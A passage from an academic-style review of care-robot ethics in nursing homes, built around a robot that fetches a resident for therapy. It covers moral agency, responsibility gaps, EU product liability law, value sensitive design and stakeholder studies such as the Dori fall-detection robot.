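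| Test | Fixed rules | Learns with tokens | Run by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders, nurse over a month | No, it never adapts | Yes | Yes, it appears to learn |
| Floridi and Sanders, engineer | No | No, only the counts change | No, only the notes change |
| Johnson | No, its purposes are the home's | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| Himma | No | No | No, unless it is conscious |
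| Véliz | No | No | No, unless it can feel |
| Semler | No, it lacks moral concepts | No, it tracks attendance and not reasons | Not shown: it uses moral words well, which may fall short of having moral concepts |

The last entry is the least certain. Semler acknowledges that some existing AI systems use even moral concepts accurately and appropriately, but does not conclude that they possess them. Possessing a concept may require being able to recombine it freely with others. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Possessing moral concepts plausibly also requires distinguishing moral norms from mere conventions. If the manager allowed residents to come to breakfast in their dressing gowns, nobody would be wronged by it, but reading residents' letters would be wrong even if the manager allowed it. A good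 language model can explain this distinction in conversation, which is some evidence that it possesses moral concepts.

The robot's explanation is weaker evidence than the same explanation from a person, because the model has learnt from many texts in which people explain such things. The robot's later actions are stronger evidence. Suppose Mrs Huber asks it not to mention her dizzy spell. It warmly promises not to, and a minute later its software sends the transcript to the nurses' station. The robot has used the word "promise" correctly, but the promise has had no effect on what it does. An engineer could look for such gaps by changing one morally relevant fact at a time, such as whether Mrs Huber has refused or merely not heard, and checking whether the robot's movements and messages change along with its words. If only the words change, the robot falls short even by Semler's standard,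 whatever one thinks about consciousness. If everything changes in the right way, across cases nobody prepared it for, Semler's side has a much stronger candidate for moral agency, though Véliz's side will still ask whether any of it matters to the robot.

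## Deciding which moral decisions to give the robot and who answers for them

Philosophers haven't agreed on what a moral agent is, but a nursing home manager still has to decide, before a robot starts work, whether it may accept a resident's refusal on its own and who will speak to the family if that ends badly. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, think philosophers should turn to such decisions too. They reviewed the debate between the standard and functional views and found that people used "moral agent" in so many senses that many of them weren't really disagreeing. They would rather ask how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agents, such as holding one another responsible.

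The home can settle much of this without a theory of consciousness. For example, it can let the robot handle a refusal, or have an engineer correct the robot after a mistake. Blame is harder to settle because many people think it is fair only if someone deserves it, and whether a robot can deserve anything brings back the question of consciousness. Behdadi and Munthe recognize this, and say that avoiding the question would require a moral argument against tying responsibility to what someone deserves. Their approach therefore answers most of what a buyer needs to know but leaves the question of blame open.

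It also faces what Behdadi and Munthe call a demarcation problem, in which a rule that excludes machines may also exclude some people. If the home held responsible only those who can explain their reasons, it would exclude a resident who lost her speech in a stroke but knows quite well what she is doing, and it would include a robot with a good language model. They don't claim to know how serious this problem is.

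Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, argues that people can ascribe moral agency and responsibility to a robot based on its appearance. People already blame one another without access to each other's minds, as Tollon also pointed out. They treat dogs in the same way and will do so with humanlike robots. Coeckelbergh calls this agency and responsibility "virtual" and considers ascribing them justified as far as the robot appears similar to a human being. The robot then warrants only virtual blame, and its real moral status stays open. This describes Mrs Huber scolding the robot fairly well, but it is a poor basis for approving a robot because the manufacturer chooses the appearance. A robot with large eyes and a contrite voice might well attract more blame than a grey box running the same software, and the manufacturer might not object to that.

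*From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) offers a safer term, "moral factor", for any part of a network of people and things that has moral implications, whether or not it is an agent. A speed bump is a moral factor, and the fetching robot clearly is too. Calling the robot a moral factor does not obscure the role of the people who built and installed it.

### Whether anyone should build moral machines

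In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about a situation, beyond questions of safety, without human input at the time. They examine and reject seven reasons for building such robots, and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Formosa and Ryan respond to their arguments point by point in *Making Moral Machines*.

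Some machine ethicists say that moral machines are inevitable, because robots will work in hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role. For example, a therapy dog doesn't need ethics, and Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, leaves the decision to the operator. Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster doesn't need morals, but argue that self-driving cars may have to choose whom to hit before any human could step in. This argument works well for cars but applies poorly to Mrs Huber, because she is sitting on her bed and can wait five minutes for a nurse.

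The argument from harm matters more here. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins observe that a lift door has a sensor to stop it closing on people, and nobody thinks it needs moral reasoning. If the aim is to prevent injuries, they say, engineers should build safe robots and call them safe. Formosa and Ryan list three situations in which safety isn't enough:

- The robot would allow harm by doing nothing.
- One person's safety competes with another's.
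- Safety conflicts with a different value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine.

Mrs Huber's refusal belongs under the last of these. A robot that pursued only her safety would keep pressing her to do her exercises. But Formosa and Ryan add the condition that handing the decision to a human must be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate. The conflict shows that somebody has to weigh the therapy against the refusal, but not that the robot has to do it when there is a nurse on duty in the building.

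Machine ethicists also argue from complexity. Engineers can't foresee every situation, so the robot needs some moral competence of its own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such machines work. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, but it does no harm because it only plays Go. Formosa and Ryan reply that fencing self-driving cars off from everyone else would lose much of their benefit. A nursing home falls between these two cases. Staff can't control what residents say, but they can keep the robot out of bedrooms and have it speak from the corridor, which handles the case of the half-dressed resident without any moral reasoning.

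Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find it inconsistent to call robots unpredictable and then ask people to trust them. Formosa and Ryan concede that giving robots moral reasoning might raise or lower public trust. Neither position therefore gives buyers a reason based on trust to choose or reject a robot with moral reasoning.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins question whether a moral robot could refuse to take part in misuse, because they doubt that anyone can say reliably what misuse is. They imagine a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner, but her car detects alcohol and won't start. Formosa and Ryan use the same example to argue for moral reasoning, since the car that strands her has none. They are right about that car, although a car with moral reasoning would need some way to tell an escape from ordinary drunk driving. In another example, an old person asks a robot for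 a fourth glass of wine. Formosa and Ryan think a relative would usually bring it, out of respect for the person's choice.

Some enthusiasts expect machines to make better moral decisions than people because machines don't get tired or have favourites. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this assumes we know the standard of moral truth, that good judgement may need emotions, and that people who hand over moral decisions lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan answer that a self-driving car may have time to calculate a response where a human driver can only react by instinct, and that this is an improvement whatever view of moral truth one holds. They take the loss of skill more seriously than the other objections, especially in care work. If the robot deals with every refusal, a new nurse may never learn how to talk with someone who doesn't want to get up.

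The last reason for building moral machines is that doing so teaches people about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it teaches little about human morality, which depends more on emotion and circumstance than on theory. Formosa and Ryan cite a medical ethics program whose makers say they derived a previously unstated principle from experts' judgements. The prospect of learning about morality is a reason to fund laboratory research, but hardly a reason to put a robot outside Mrs Huber's door.

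Part of the dispute is about what to call an artificial moral agent. Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019), who replied to the critique as machine ethicists, also include implicit ethical agents. By their definition, a robot with a fixed rule against entering bedrooms already qualifies, while van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call it a safe robot. The substantive disagreement is over software that weighs people's interests with no human involved. Formosa and Ryan want to decide this case by case, which is more sensible than a general ban, but under their own conditions the fetching robot would decide little alone.

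### Which parts of the job need a person

Even if a nurse can take over from the robot, someone has to decide when. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, propose basing this decision on the nature of the activity. A goal-directed activity is done mainly for a result outside itself, as surgery is done for the patient's recovery. A practice-oriented activity is done for its own sake, as when friends meet for a drink for reasons other than thirst.

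Most care is a mixture, and the same act can fit both descriptions. Lifting a patient from bed to wheelchair is a kind of transport, which has to be safe and efficient, but it also lets a nurse make eye contact, build trust and check the patient's physical and neurological state. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe consider both descriptions legitimate, so they would largely let the patient choose between a machine and a carer. They add that a nursing home can't meet every preference, and that once it has paid for robots, economic pressure may remove the human option.

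Some tasks can be divided between a robot and a nurse. Nurses collect urine from children having chemotherapy, and the toxins in it can pass through the nurses' skin. Collecting the sample has a clear external goal, so a robot could do it. In the design that Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe, a nurse must confirm that she is there before the robot goes in and again when it comes out, and she decides where the sample goes next. The robot takes over the dangerous part, while the nurse keeps her contact with the child and remains accountable for the result.

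The table sorts the fetching robot's six tasks in this way. Staff who know their residents might sort some of them differently.

| Task | Main point | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the assignment | The result | The robot, from a list that staff draw up |
| Find the resident | The result, at some cost in privacy | The robot, stopping at bedroom doors |
| Remind her | The result, until she hesitates or refuses | The robot first, then a nurse |
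| Guide her to the therapy room | Depends on the resident | Whichever she prefers, if staffing allows |
| Stay in contact on the way | Mostly the doing | A person for frail or lonely residents, otherwise the robot |
| Hand her over | The result, and news of how she is | The robot, with the therapist confirming |

The reminder can turn into a health check. If Mrs Huber has forgotten her appointment, any device can remind her, but if she mentions that she was dizzy in the night, a nurse would sit down, ask questions and perhaps take her blood pressure. On the walk, the robot only follows a route, whereas a nurse would also see Mrs Huber reaching for the handrail. When a robot takes over the walk, that observation is lost unless somebody arranges another way to make it. The test is good at finding such losses but doesn't measure how much they matter, and a home with one nurse for thirty residents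 may decide to accept some of them.

### When nobody seems to be to blame

Handing even a small decision to a machine raises the problem described in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Traditionally, the operator answers for a machine as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator by explaining in the manual what to expect. A machine that learns in use upsets this arrangement, because neither party can predict what it will do.

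Matthias gives the example of a robot pet that can change the way it walks. It learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops through the flat and injures a small child. The parents didn't teach it to gallop, and the manufacturer didn't program it to. Matthias argues that responsibility requires control, and that nobody had enough control here. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and it seems that no one can fairly be blamed. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines and will have to deal with the gap.

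The argument moves too quickly from the particular to the general. The manufacturer couldn't predict that this pet would gallop on this carpet, but anyone who sells a toy that can alter its own gait can foresee that it may run too fast, and can limit its speed. Similarly, the maker of a fetching robot that learns how long to wait before asking again can't know which interval it will settle on for Mrs Huber, but can fix a maximum number of requests. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings, but sets this aside as a different point, although for a buyer it is close to the main one.

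Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, find several problems under the one name. Large organisations, they note, produced such gaps long before machines could learn. Applied to the nursing home, the four gaps look like this:

- **Culpability:** Mrs Huber comes to harm, and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- **Moral accountability:** Her daughter asks why the robot left her alone, and the nurse can't explain it because the software is opaque to her.
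- **Public accountability:** The home belongs to the city, and only a private supplier understands the system by which it makes decisions.
- **Active responsibility:** The engineers measured punctuality and never thought it their job to ask what else might go wrong.

A remedy for one of these gaps can leave the others open. Compulsory insurance would pay for a broken hip, but the daughter would still have no explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise those who think the gap can't be closed, those who deny it exists, and those who expect a single law or technical tool to close it. They propose "meaningful human control", still only a sketch, in which the whole system of people and machines is designed to follow the relevant human reasons and capacities.

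Formosa and Ryan treat responsibility as a practical problem that regulation or convention can solve. A dog's owner is responsible for the dog without controlling its every move, and the law could make owners or manufacturers responsible for robots in the same way. They acknowledge that this may leave what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap, because people often want to see a particular person punished. Behdadi and Munthe report another suggestion, that the humans involved agree in advance who will take responsibility, but object that no agreement can remove blame from a moral agent who deserves it. That objection hardly applies to robots now on sale, which are not moral agents in the demanding sense, so the home and the manufacturer can set out in the purchase contract who is responsible for what.

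A few philosophers would assign some of the responsibility to the robot itself. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that praise and blame make people behave because approval is pleasant and disapproval hurts, and that they can't act directly on anyone's reasons. The standard these practices actually set is therefore reliable compliance with moral rules, and a robot that met it would be a morally responsible agent, even without consciousness. Gogoshin also describes two related proposals. Christian List argues that an AI system, like a corporation, could be responsible if it could make moral judgements and act on them, obtain the relevant information and control its choices. Daniel Tigard divides responsibility into several kinds and thinks a machine might qualify for some of them.

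Gogoshin has a point about people, since many keep promises mainly because others would mind if they didn't. But blame improves people because it hurts, and a robot that fails doesn't feel hurt, so Gogoshin suggests other structures of accountability to make up for this. In a nursing home, somebody would have to reprogram the robot, withdraw it or pay compensation, and Mrs Huber's family is already trying to find the people responsible for doing so.

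### Whom people blame for the same choice

Psychologists have tested whether people judge robots the same way they judge humans. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* by Malle and Scheutz used a dilemma in which a human or a robot can either sacrifice one person to save four or do nothing. Participants blamed the human more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot more for doing nothing. This asymmetry first appeared in 2015, in two online experiments with a total of 316 participants, and Malle and Scheutz found it again in three further studies. It appeared when a picture showed a mechanical-looking robot, but not when the robot looked human.

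*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared participants in Japan and the United States. The two groups differed somewhat in how much they treated robots as moral agents and which norms they applied to them, but both put more blame on robots that failed to intervene.

Other experiments show no special standard for machines. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies of humans and autonomous machines acting together. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether it was a human or a machine. These results may be compatible with those from the sacrifice dilemma. People disagree about the right choice in that dilemma, which leaves more room for different expectations of robots and humans than a plain breach of a norm does.

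In Meier and colleagues' third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. An angry family may therefore blame the robot and put less blame on the manager who configured it, or excuse a bad robot because a nurse was nearby. Neither reaction shows who deserves the blame. A robot that leaves after a refusal also resembles the robot that failed to intervene, but it differs greatly because Mrs Huber asked it to leave.

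### A refusal that ends in a fall

Suppose Mrs Huber tells the robot that she isn't going, that she was dizzy in the night, and that the nurse needn't know. The robot accepts her refusal, as critics of pushy machines would want, enters "declined" in its log and leaves. Nobody has checked on her since breakfast when, at half past ten, she gets up to go to the bathroom, falls and breaks her hip.

Mrs Huber may skip therapy if she likes, so it was reasonable to accept her refusal. The mistake was to treat her refusal and her dizziness as a single event labelled "declined", which left out the symptom.

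The maker answers for what the robot can recognise and what it does by default. A company that sells a talking robot for people in their eighties should expect them to mention dizziness, chest pain and falls. If its engineers gave the robot no way to pass this on, they left out something obvious. If the maker states clearly in the manual that the robot doesn't report symptoms, and the home bought it on those terms, more of the responsibility moves to the home, much as in Matthias's traditional arrangement. Some stays with the maker, because a warning is a weak substitute for a function the maker could easily have built.

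The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that day to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, even if they cause a fall in 2027. As before, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. It counts medically recognised psychological harm as an injury, but not a breach of privacy alone. If the robot had only betrayed Mrs Huber's confidence and she hadn't fallen, she would have to rely on other laws.

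She would still need to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her fall. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the needs of its intended users and its ability to keep learning after sale. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once she has shown that it is likely. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. For compensation, these rules close much of the gap that Matthias described, but a manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, unless national law rules out that defence.

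The home uses the robot but doesn't make it, so what it owes Mrs Huber depends on national rules on contracts and negligence. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. If the robot is defective, the home's negligence doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes her, though the two may later dispute how to share the compensation.

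The home has a moral duty to explain more than the law may require. Someone there decided that a refusal would only be logged. Before the robot came, a nurse would have gone to the room, heard the refusal in person and seen how Mrs Huber looked. The home owes the family an explanation of why it cut that visit and put nothing in its place.

The nurse's responsibility depends on which messages she received. If the robot sent none, she can be judged only on her ordinary duties that morning. If her screen showed "declined, reports dizziness" at 9:45 and she ignored it when she had time to respond, she shares the blame. She has a much better excuse if the robot had sent her forty trivial messages since seven o'clock.

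One remedy, in the case of the urine-sample robot, would be to keep a refusal open on the nurse's screen until she has spoken to the resident and closed it herself. The robot would then have to tell Mrs Huber that it can't keep her dizziness secret. If a home fetches 40 residents three times a week and one in ten attempts is refused, this adds twelve short visits a week. Having the nurse close each refusal also puts her name on every entry, which makes her the easiest person to blame when something goes wrong, so the log should record how many residents she was looking after at the time.

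## Finding out which values matter, and to whom

Keeping a refusal open on the nurse's screen until she has visited puts Mrs Huber's safety ahead of her wish to be left alone. That may be the right choice, but the manager can hardly know without asking Mrs Huber, the nurse and everyone else who would live with the rule. Designers have a fairly settled procedure for this:

1. List everyone the robot affects, including people who never use it.
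2. Go through the robot's tasks one at a time and ask these people what matters to them in each.
3. Look for value tensions.
4. Decide how to resolve each tension, and record why.
5. Write requirements that an engineer can build and test.

Examining values task by task is worth the effort. Nearly everyone agrees that privacy matters, but people can still want different things when a robot stops at their bedroom door.

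### Value sensitive design and IEEE 7000

The procedure comes from value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman introduced in the 1990s. Its aim, according to *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019), is to make human values a central criterion of design, alongside performance and ease of use. A design team carries out three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the technology affects and which values are at stake. In the empirical investigation, it asks or observes those people, and in the technical investigation, it examines how particular features help or harm the values.

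*A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020) sets out the usual steps. The team can start from a value, a technology or a setting. It lists the direct stakeholders, who use the technology, and the indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. For example, Mrs Huber's daughter becomes an indirect stakeholder when her mother tells the robot about the daughter's divorce. The team then notes the benefits and harms for each group and matches them to values, which reveals possible conflicts.

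For the last step, many designers use the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's values hierarchy. It has abstract values at the top and design requirements at the bottom, and each lower item exists for the sake of a higher one. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) stresses that the lower items can't be deduced from the higher ones. For example, privacy doesn't logically imply that a robot should knock and wait ten seconds, and another home could reasonably choose a different rule. Someone therefore has to justify each step down the hierarchy, and residents or staff can challenge it.

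In 2021 the engineers' association IEEE turned this kind of work into a standard, IEEE 7000, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted a year later. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) divides the work into five processes:

- exploring the setting and how the system will operate in it
- eliciting values and ranking them
- defining ethical requirements
- designing to reduce ethical risks
- managing transparency

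The standard also assigns roles within the project team and applies ethical theories to the search for values, so that the team doesn't depend only on what people happen to mention. Its most useful addition is traceability, which means the team keeps a record linking each value to the requirements and design features that serve it. If the robot waits at bedroom doors, the manager can look up which value the waiting serves, and if a later software update removes the wait, someone should notice which value is affected.

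The standard is voluntary, and ISO/IEC/IEEE state that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms that apply values such as fairness and privacy. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) report in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* that case studies have tested the approach. Both belonged to the working group that wrote the standard, and Spiekermann was its vice chair, so a buyer would want evidence from outsiders too. A home can still ask a manufacturer for its IEEE 7000 records, which would show how the team reached its decisions but wouldn't guarantee that those decisions were good.

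### Four starting lists

Most teams start with a list of values from earlier work, and their choice of list affects the robot they end up with.

Aimee van Wynsberghe's care-centred value sensitive design starts from the idea that care is something people do together. She adapted a scheme by the political theorist Joan Tronto, summarised in *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices*, that divides care into four stages, each with its own value: caring about someone (attentiveness), caring for them (responsibility), giving the care (competence) and receiving it (responsiveness). Van Wynsberghe replaced responsiveness with reciprocity to emphasise that the relationship runs both ways. Designers who follow her study the setting, the care practice, the people involved and the type of robot, and then ask whether the robot would help or hinder the four values.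 The method is widely admired but little used, and *From care practices to speculative vignettes* notes that its authors knew of no empirical study that had followed it.

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, propose six values: autonomy, safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness. They put autonomy first, even above safety. But they had in mind frail people who still have the mental capacity to decide for themselves, especially those living alone at home. Mrs Huber has that capacity, but she shares her nurses with other residents, some of whom have dementia.

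Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel worry that software which learns may develop in ways its designers didn't intend. They would add principles specific to AI and keep monitoring a system for unintended effects, according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* (Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues, 2021) applies the approach to care robots for older people, using three layers of values. Designers first take values to promote, such as good health, from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. They then take values to respect from the European Commission's ethics guidelines: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Finally, they add values specific to the setting. In the worked example of a hospital robot, the researchers derived these by analysis, without asking anyone in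 a hospital.

The newest list is part of the HRI Value Compass, a web tool for researchers in human-robot interaction. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) narrowed 2,079 database records down to 43 papers on robots in health care, education and private homes. Two focus groups of experts in the ethics of technology then reviewed the values the team found. The first version of the list included autonomy, connectedness, empowerment, equality, honour, kindness, privacy, truth and welfare. Many of these values raise both hopes and fears. Under connectedness, for example, a robot may bring people together or take the place of human company. Honour includes a warning against tricking users into seeing the robot as human.

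The table shows how the lists might lead to different designs for when Mrs Huber refuses to go to therapy. None of the four sources discusses her case, so the designs are only plausible readings of the lists.

| Starting list | What it assumes | Likely design |
|---|---|---|
| Van Wynsberghe's care-centred design | Care happens between people, and the robot joins an existing practice | The robot calls the nurse, who talks to her |
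| Sorell and Draper | The user can decide for herself and may take risks | The robot explains the benefit once, accepts her refusal and leaves |
| Umbrello and van de Poel | Public bodies have already settled some values | The robot can explain what it did, and its maker keeps checking for side effects |
| Abbo and colleagues | The interaction itself creates moral problems | The robot never flatters her, makes her feel guilty or acts hurt |

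The Hyodol doll's line "I waited for you all day" would probably fail the last of these tests, but a designer using only Sorell and Draper's six values might well approve it as good for social connectedness.

The ranking of values also depends on who does it. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study in which experts from care services and the robot industry ranked the social values of care robots. The experts ranked technological innovation and benefits for labour and health highest, and autonomy lower.

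### What 23 people wanted from the fetching robot

The fetching robot comes from Zhong and Schmiedel's own study, which is a good example of the first four steps. They recruited 23 people at a nursing home in Switzerland: five residents, eight care workers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. They counted residents, care workers and therapists as direct stakeholders. They invited the residents and bystanders after an information session, and a contact person at the home found the others.

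Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and followed the robot's six tasks. The interviewer first asked open questions, such as what matters when someone reminds a resident of an appointment now, and what would matter if a robot did it. Participants then saw 14 cards, each with a value and its definition. The values were autonomy, calmness, empathy, competence, courtesy, curiosity, fairness, helpfulness, privacy, respect, responsibility, safety, trust and well-being. For each task, participants picked the three values they considered most important and explained why.

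Two 90-minute focus groups followed. In one, five care staff, three therapists and a bystander discussed the benefits and difficulties they expected. In the other, three residents, accompanied by a member of the care staff, watched a real robot demonstrate ways of interacting with them and said what they thought.

One researcher coded the transcripts and a colleague independently checked which values the codes expressed. They identified 22 values, the 14 on the cards and eight new ones: care, collaboration, efficiency, enjoyment, individuality, perceived control, humour and mindfulness. Participants mentioned competence most often, then individuality, trust and safety, while autonomy ranked much lower.

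These counts are a poor measure of importance, because a value can be decisive even if it matters at only one moment. Zhong and Schmiedel point out that autonomy comes up mainly when a resident refuses therapy, whereas safety is a concern throughout the journey. Participants chose every card more than once, which is weak evidence for the list, although Zhong and Schmiedel treat it as support. If all 23 people picked three cards for each of six tasks, they made 414 choices among 14 cards, so an unchosen card would have been surprising. The eight values that weren't on the cards are more informative.

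People's comments about the cards are more useful than how often they chose each one. Residents understood respect as the robot accepting their decisions. Two relatives thought the robot should also have some authority, and use it politely, or residents might not follow it. On privacy, one resident was content for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission first. These two residents need different robots, or at least different settings, but an engineer couldn't tell that from the word "privacy" on a list.

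#### Calmness and collaboration

Zhong and Schmiedel consider calmness and collaboration under-researched in work on care robots. For the people in this home, a calm robot approaches slowly, does one thing at a time, gives residents time to get ready and notices whether they want to talk. Calmness also matters for safety, because a fright can make a frail person fall, but it could easily conflict with punctuality.

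Collaboration mattered mostly to staff. They wanted the robot to tell them when it had found a resident, when someone refused and when someone seemed unwell. Therapists and care workers also hoped it would pass news between them. Care workers saw themselves as helping the robot too, for instance by dressing a resident when it asked for assistance. So when the robot finds Mrs Huber half dressed, it could ask someone to help her with her blouse.

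#### Four tensions

| Tension | What people wanted | Proposed resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and care | All groups except the residents wanted the robot to encourage a reluctant resident, but everyone agreed that the resident decides | Explain the benefits, accept a refusal and notify staff |
| Autonomy and safety | Some residents wanted to return from therapy alone, while care workers feared accidents and having to search for them | Negotiate, let the resident go and notify staff |
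| Individuality and privacy | People liked personal conversation, but relatives didn't want the robot to have information about the family | Talk about current events, and turn to personal topics only if the resident does |
| Collaboration and privacy | Care workers wanted to know about residents' physical and mental condition, while residents expected confidentiality | Ask the resident before passing anything on |

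Zhong and Schmiedel worked out these resolutions themselves from what the participants had told them. In the second case, they side with the residents against a care worker who said that safety comes first. A home that wants to adopt the resolutions should therefore discuss them with the people concerned.

The last tension applies to Mrs Huber's case. A resident holding the trust card expected that anything told to the robot would stay confidential. Care workers agreed in general but made an exception for health, which is what Mrs Huber wants to keep private. Asking for her consent to share the information would work well if she agreed, but she has already said no. Under the proposed resolutions, the nurse would then learn that she had refused therapy, since staff hear of every refusal, but not that she was dizzy.

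The nurse can still visit the resident and ask her in person, but a nurse who doesn't know about the dizziness may see other residents first. For a resident at risk of falling, the home would do better to agree with her in advance on a short list of symptoms that the robot always reports, and to have the robot remind her of the list when she starts to confide in it. She would have less privacy than Zhong and Schmiedel intend, but she would know which symptoms the robot was certain to report.

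They suggest writing such a decision down by specifying functions, interactions and processes. Here the function is a message to the nurse, the interaction is what the robot says before Mrs Huber confides in it, and the process is how the home agrees the list with her and reviews it.

### From a bathroom camera to a requirement

The robot Dori, a teddy bear on wheels for frail older people living at home, is the clearest example of how a tension between values can lead to a working device. In *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) put a dilemma to 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical staff. Mr A has nearly fallen twice, so he leaves the bathroom door open and lets the robot watch him, but he doesn't want it to watch while he undresses. The participants had to decide whether the robot should stop watching then.

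The participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

| Question | Care workers | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Is filming by a robot compatible with dignity? (7 = yes) | 5.23 | 3.96 |
| Should the robot stop filming at once when told to? (7 = yes) | 3.82 | 5.28 |
| Does detecting falls matter more than dignity or privacy? (7 = yes) | 6.41 | 5.48 |

The difference over stopping the camera at once was statistically significant, but the care workers' average was only just below the midpoint of 4, so they were closer to undecided than to insisting that it stay on. Both groups agreed more clearly that older people or their guardians should be able to change the privacy settings.

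Kim and colleagues looked for a design that would detect falls without keeping pictures. Their reasoning fits a values hierarchy:

| Level | Safety | Dignity and privacy |
|---|---|---|
| What the value demands here | Someone learns quickly that Mr A has fallen | Nobody sees or keeps a picture of him undressed |
| Requirement | Recognise a fall from the position of his joints and send an alert | Turn each image into joint coordinates, store no images and record only events such as falls |

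Dori's software uses a Google program that marks 33 points on the body in each camera image, and Dori needs 17 of them. The program gives each point's position as a fraction of the image's width and height. A joint counts as moving if it has shifted by more than 0.05 from its average position in the previous four images. If Mr A's wrist was at an average height of 0.60 and is now at 0.52, the software registers a movement, but at 0.57 it would not. To recognise a fall, the software fits a three-dimensional figure to the points and tracks the angles of its joints. When someone sat down and stood up again, the hip angle rose to about 70 degrees and returned to zero. In a demonstration of a fall, it went to minus 70.

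This solution is clever because it removes much of the conflict that participants were asked to judge. A thief or a curious relative who got into the robot's memory would find no pictures of Mr A. But Kim and colleagues demonstrated the method without measuring how many real falls it catches or how often it raises a false alarm. They also had not yet tested it in the field with older people.

The design also only partly meets Mr A's request not to be watched, because the robot still has to point a camera at him to find his joints. If he tells Dori to turn the camera off, it first explains why monitoring is necessary and asks him to confirm. It turns the camera off if he says no again, although during some care tasks it may ask up to three times. Kim and colleagues based these settings on the care workers' judgements, because the robot was to take over part of their job. It would be better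 for the robot to turn the camera off at his first "no" and explain afterwards, so that he doesn't have to argue while undressing.

They didn't ask any older people about the dilemma, and assumed that older people's goals would be the same as their families'. Other studies suggest the choice of sensor was sound anyway. In *Attitudes and perspectives of older adults on technologies for assessing frailty*, 14 participants said they would be uncomfortable with an ordinary camera at home, while all were more positive about a depth camera that showed only a silhouette. "You can't see what I'm wearing," one of them said. The family carers in *Exploring the Needs and Requirements of Informal Caregivers of Older Adults* opposed cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms, so the assumption that families would side with professional care workers also looks doubtful.

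Engineers can also track people without a camera. *An Informationally Structured Room for Robotic Assistance* describes a room that tracks its occupant with a laser scanner at floor level and motion sensors in the slippers. Its designers acknowledge that recording someone's activities this way can still raise ethical problems. Some people may also prefer a robot's help to a person's in the bathroom. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* argues that robotic help is ethically preferable in tasks such as personal hygiene, where people want and expect privacy.

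Dori's solution would need changes to work in the nursing home. Joint coordinates can show that Mrs Huber is sitting on her bed, but they contain nothing about her blouse. A fetch-and-carry robot that kept only the coordinates couldn't tell whether she was dressed, so it would also need a requirement to stop at every bedroom door until someone invites it in.

### Who gets asked, and about what

Interviews with five residents can show that a concern exists, but they can't show how common it is or rule out other concerns. If one resident in five strongly objects to a robot in the bedroom, a random sample of five has about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) of including none of them. Zhong and Schmiedel's residents were volunteers, so the study was more likely to miss people who dislike robots. Small groups are normal in this field. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, in *The Promises and Challenges for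 Ethical Carebots*, report on a pilot for people with mild cognitive impairment that involved 11 older adults and nine family members. *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia* calls for large comparative studies in real settings, partly because attitudes differ between cultures. On a smaller scale, a home can repeat the interviews with its own residents after a month of use.

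People with severe dementia can't easily take part in a 45-minute interview about value cards, and every substitute has drawbacks. Care workers know their residents well, but they also benefit from a quiet shift. For *Ethical dimensions of human-robot interactions in the care of older people*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues held 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands and found that older people and their carers had contrasting views of how well older users would take to technology.

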